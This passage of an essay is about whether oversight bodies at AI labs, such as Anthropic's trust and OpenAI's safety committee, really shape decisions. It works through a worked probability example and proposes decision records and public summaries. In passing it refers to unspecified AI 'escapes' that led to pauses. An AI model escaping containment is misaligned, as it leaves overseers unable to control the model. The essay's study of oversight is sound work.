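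Silence is therefore only weak evidence that a body does nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a trust influences its lab. If it does, there is a 40% chance that outsiders would have heard of at least one changed decision by now. If it doesn't, there is a 5% chance that they would have heard a misleading story of one. Hearing nothing should then lower the 50% to about 39%.

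Now suppose the lab has to report every major decision that changed after the trustees saw it, so that outsiders would hear of a real case 90% of the time. If they still heard of none, the chance that the trustees had changed a major decision would fall to about 10%. The argument that the trustees' successes may be invisible is strong mainly because the labs disclose so little, and they could disclose more.

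Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a suitable record. Before each important decision, the lab would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse it. Later it would add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is the most informative figure, because most useful objections come before anyone has to order a stop.

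Anthropic's summary could give the date the trustees first saw the plan to drop the pause commitment, and say whether any of them objected and what the company changed as a result. It could do the same for Mythos and the Pentagon's demand. OpenAI could say when managers first told the safety committee about the escapes, and who ordered each pause. Either lab could wait a year before publishing if the details were sensitive. Anthropic's trustees could include their summary in the commentary they already write for the company's annual public benefit report. If they reported several years in a row that no plan had changed after they saw it, few people would still believe that they influence the company behind the scenes.
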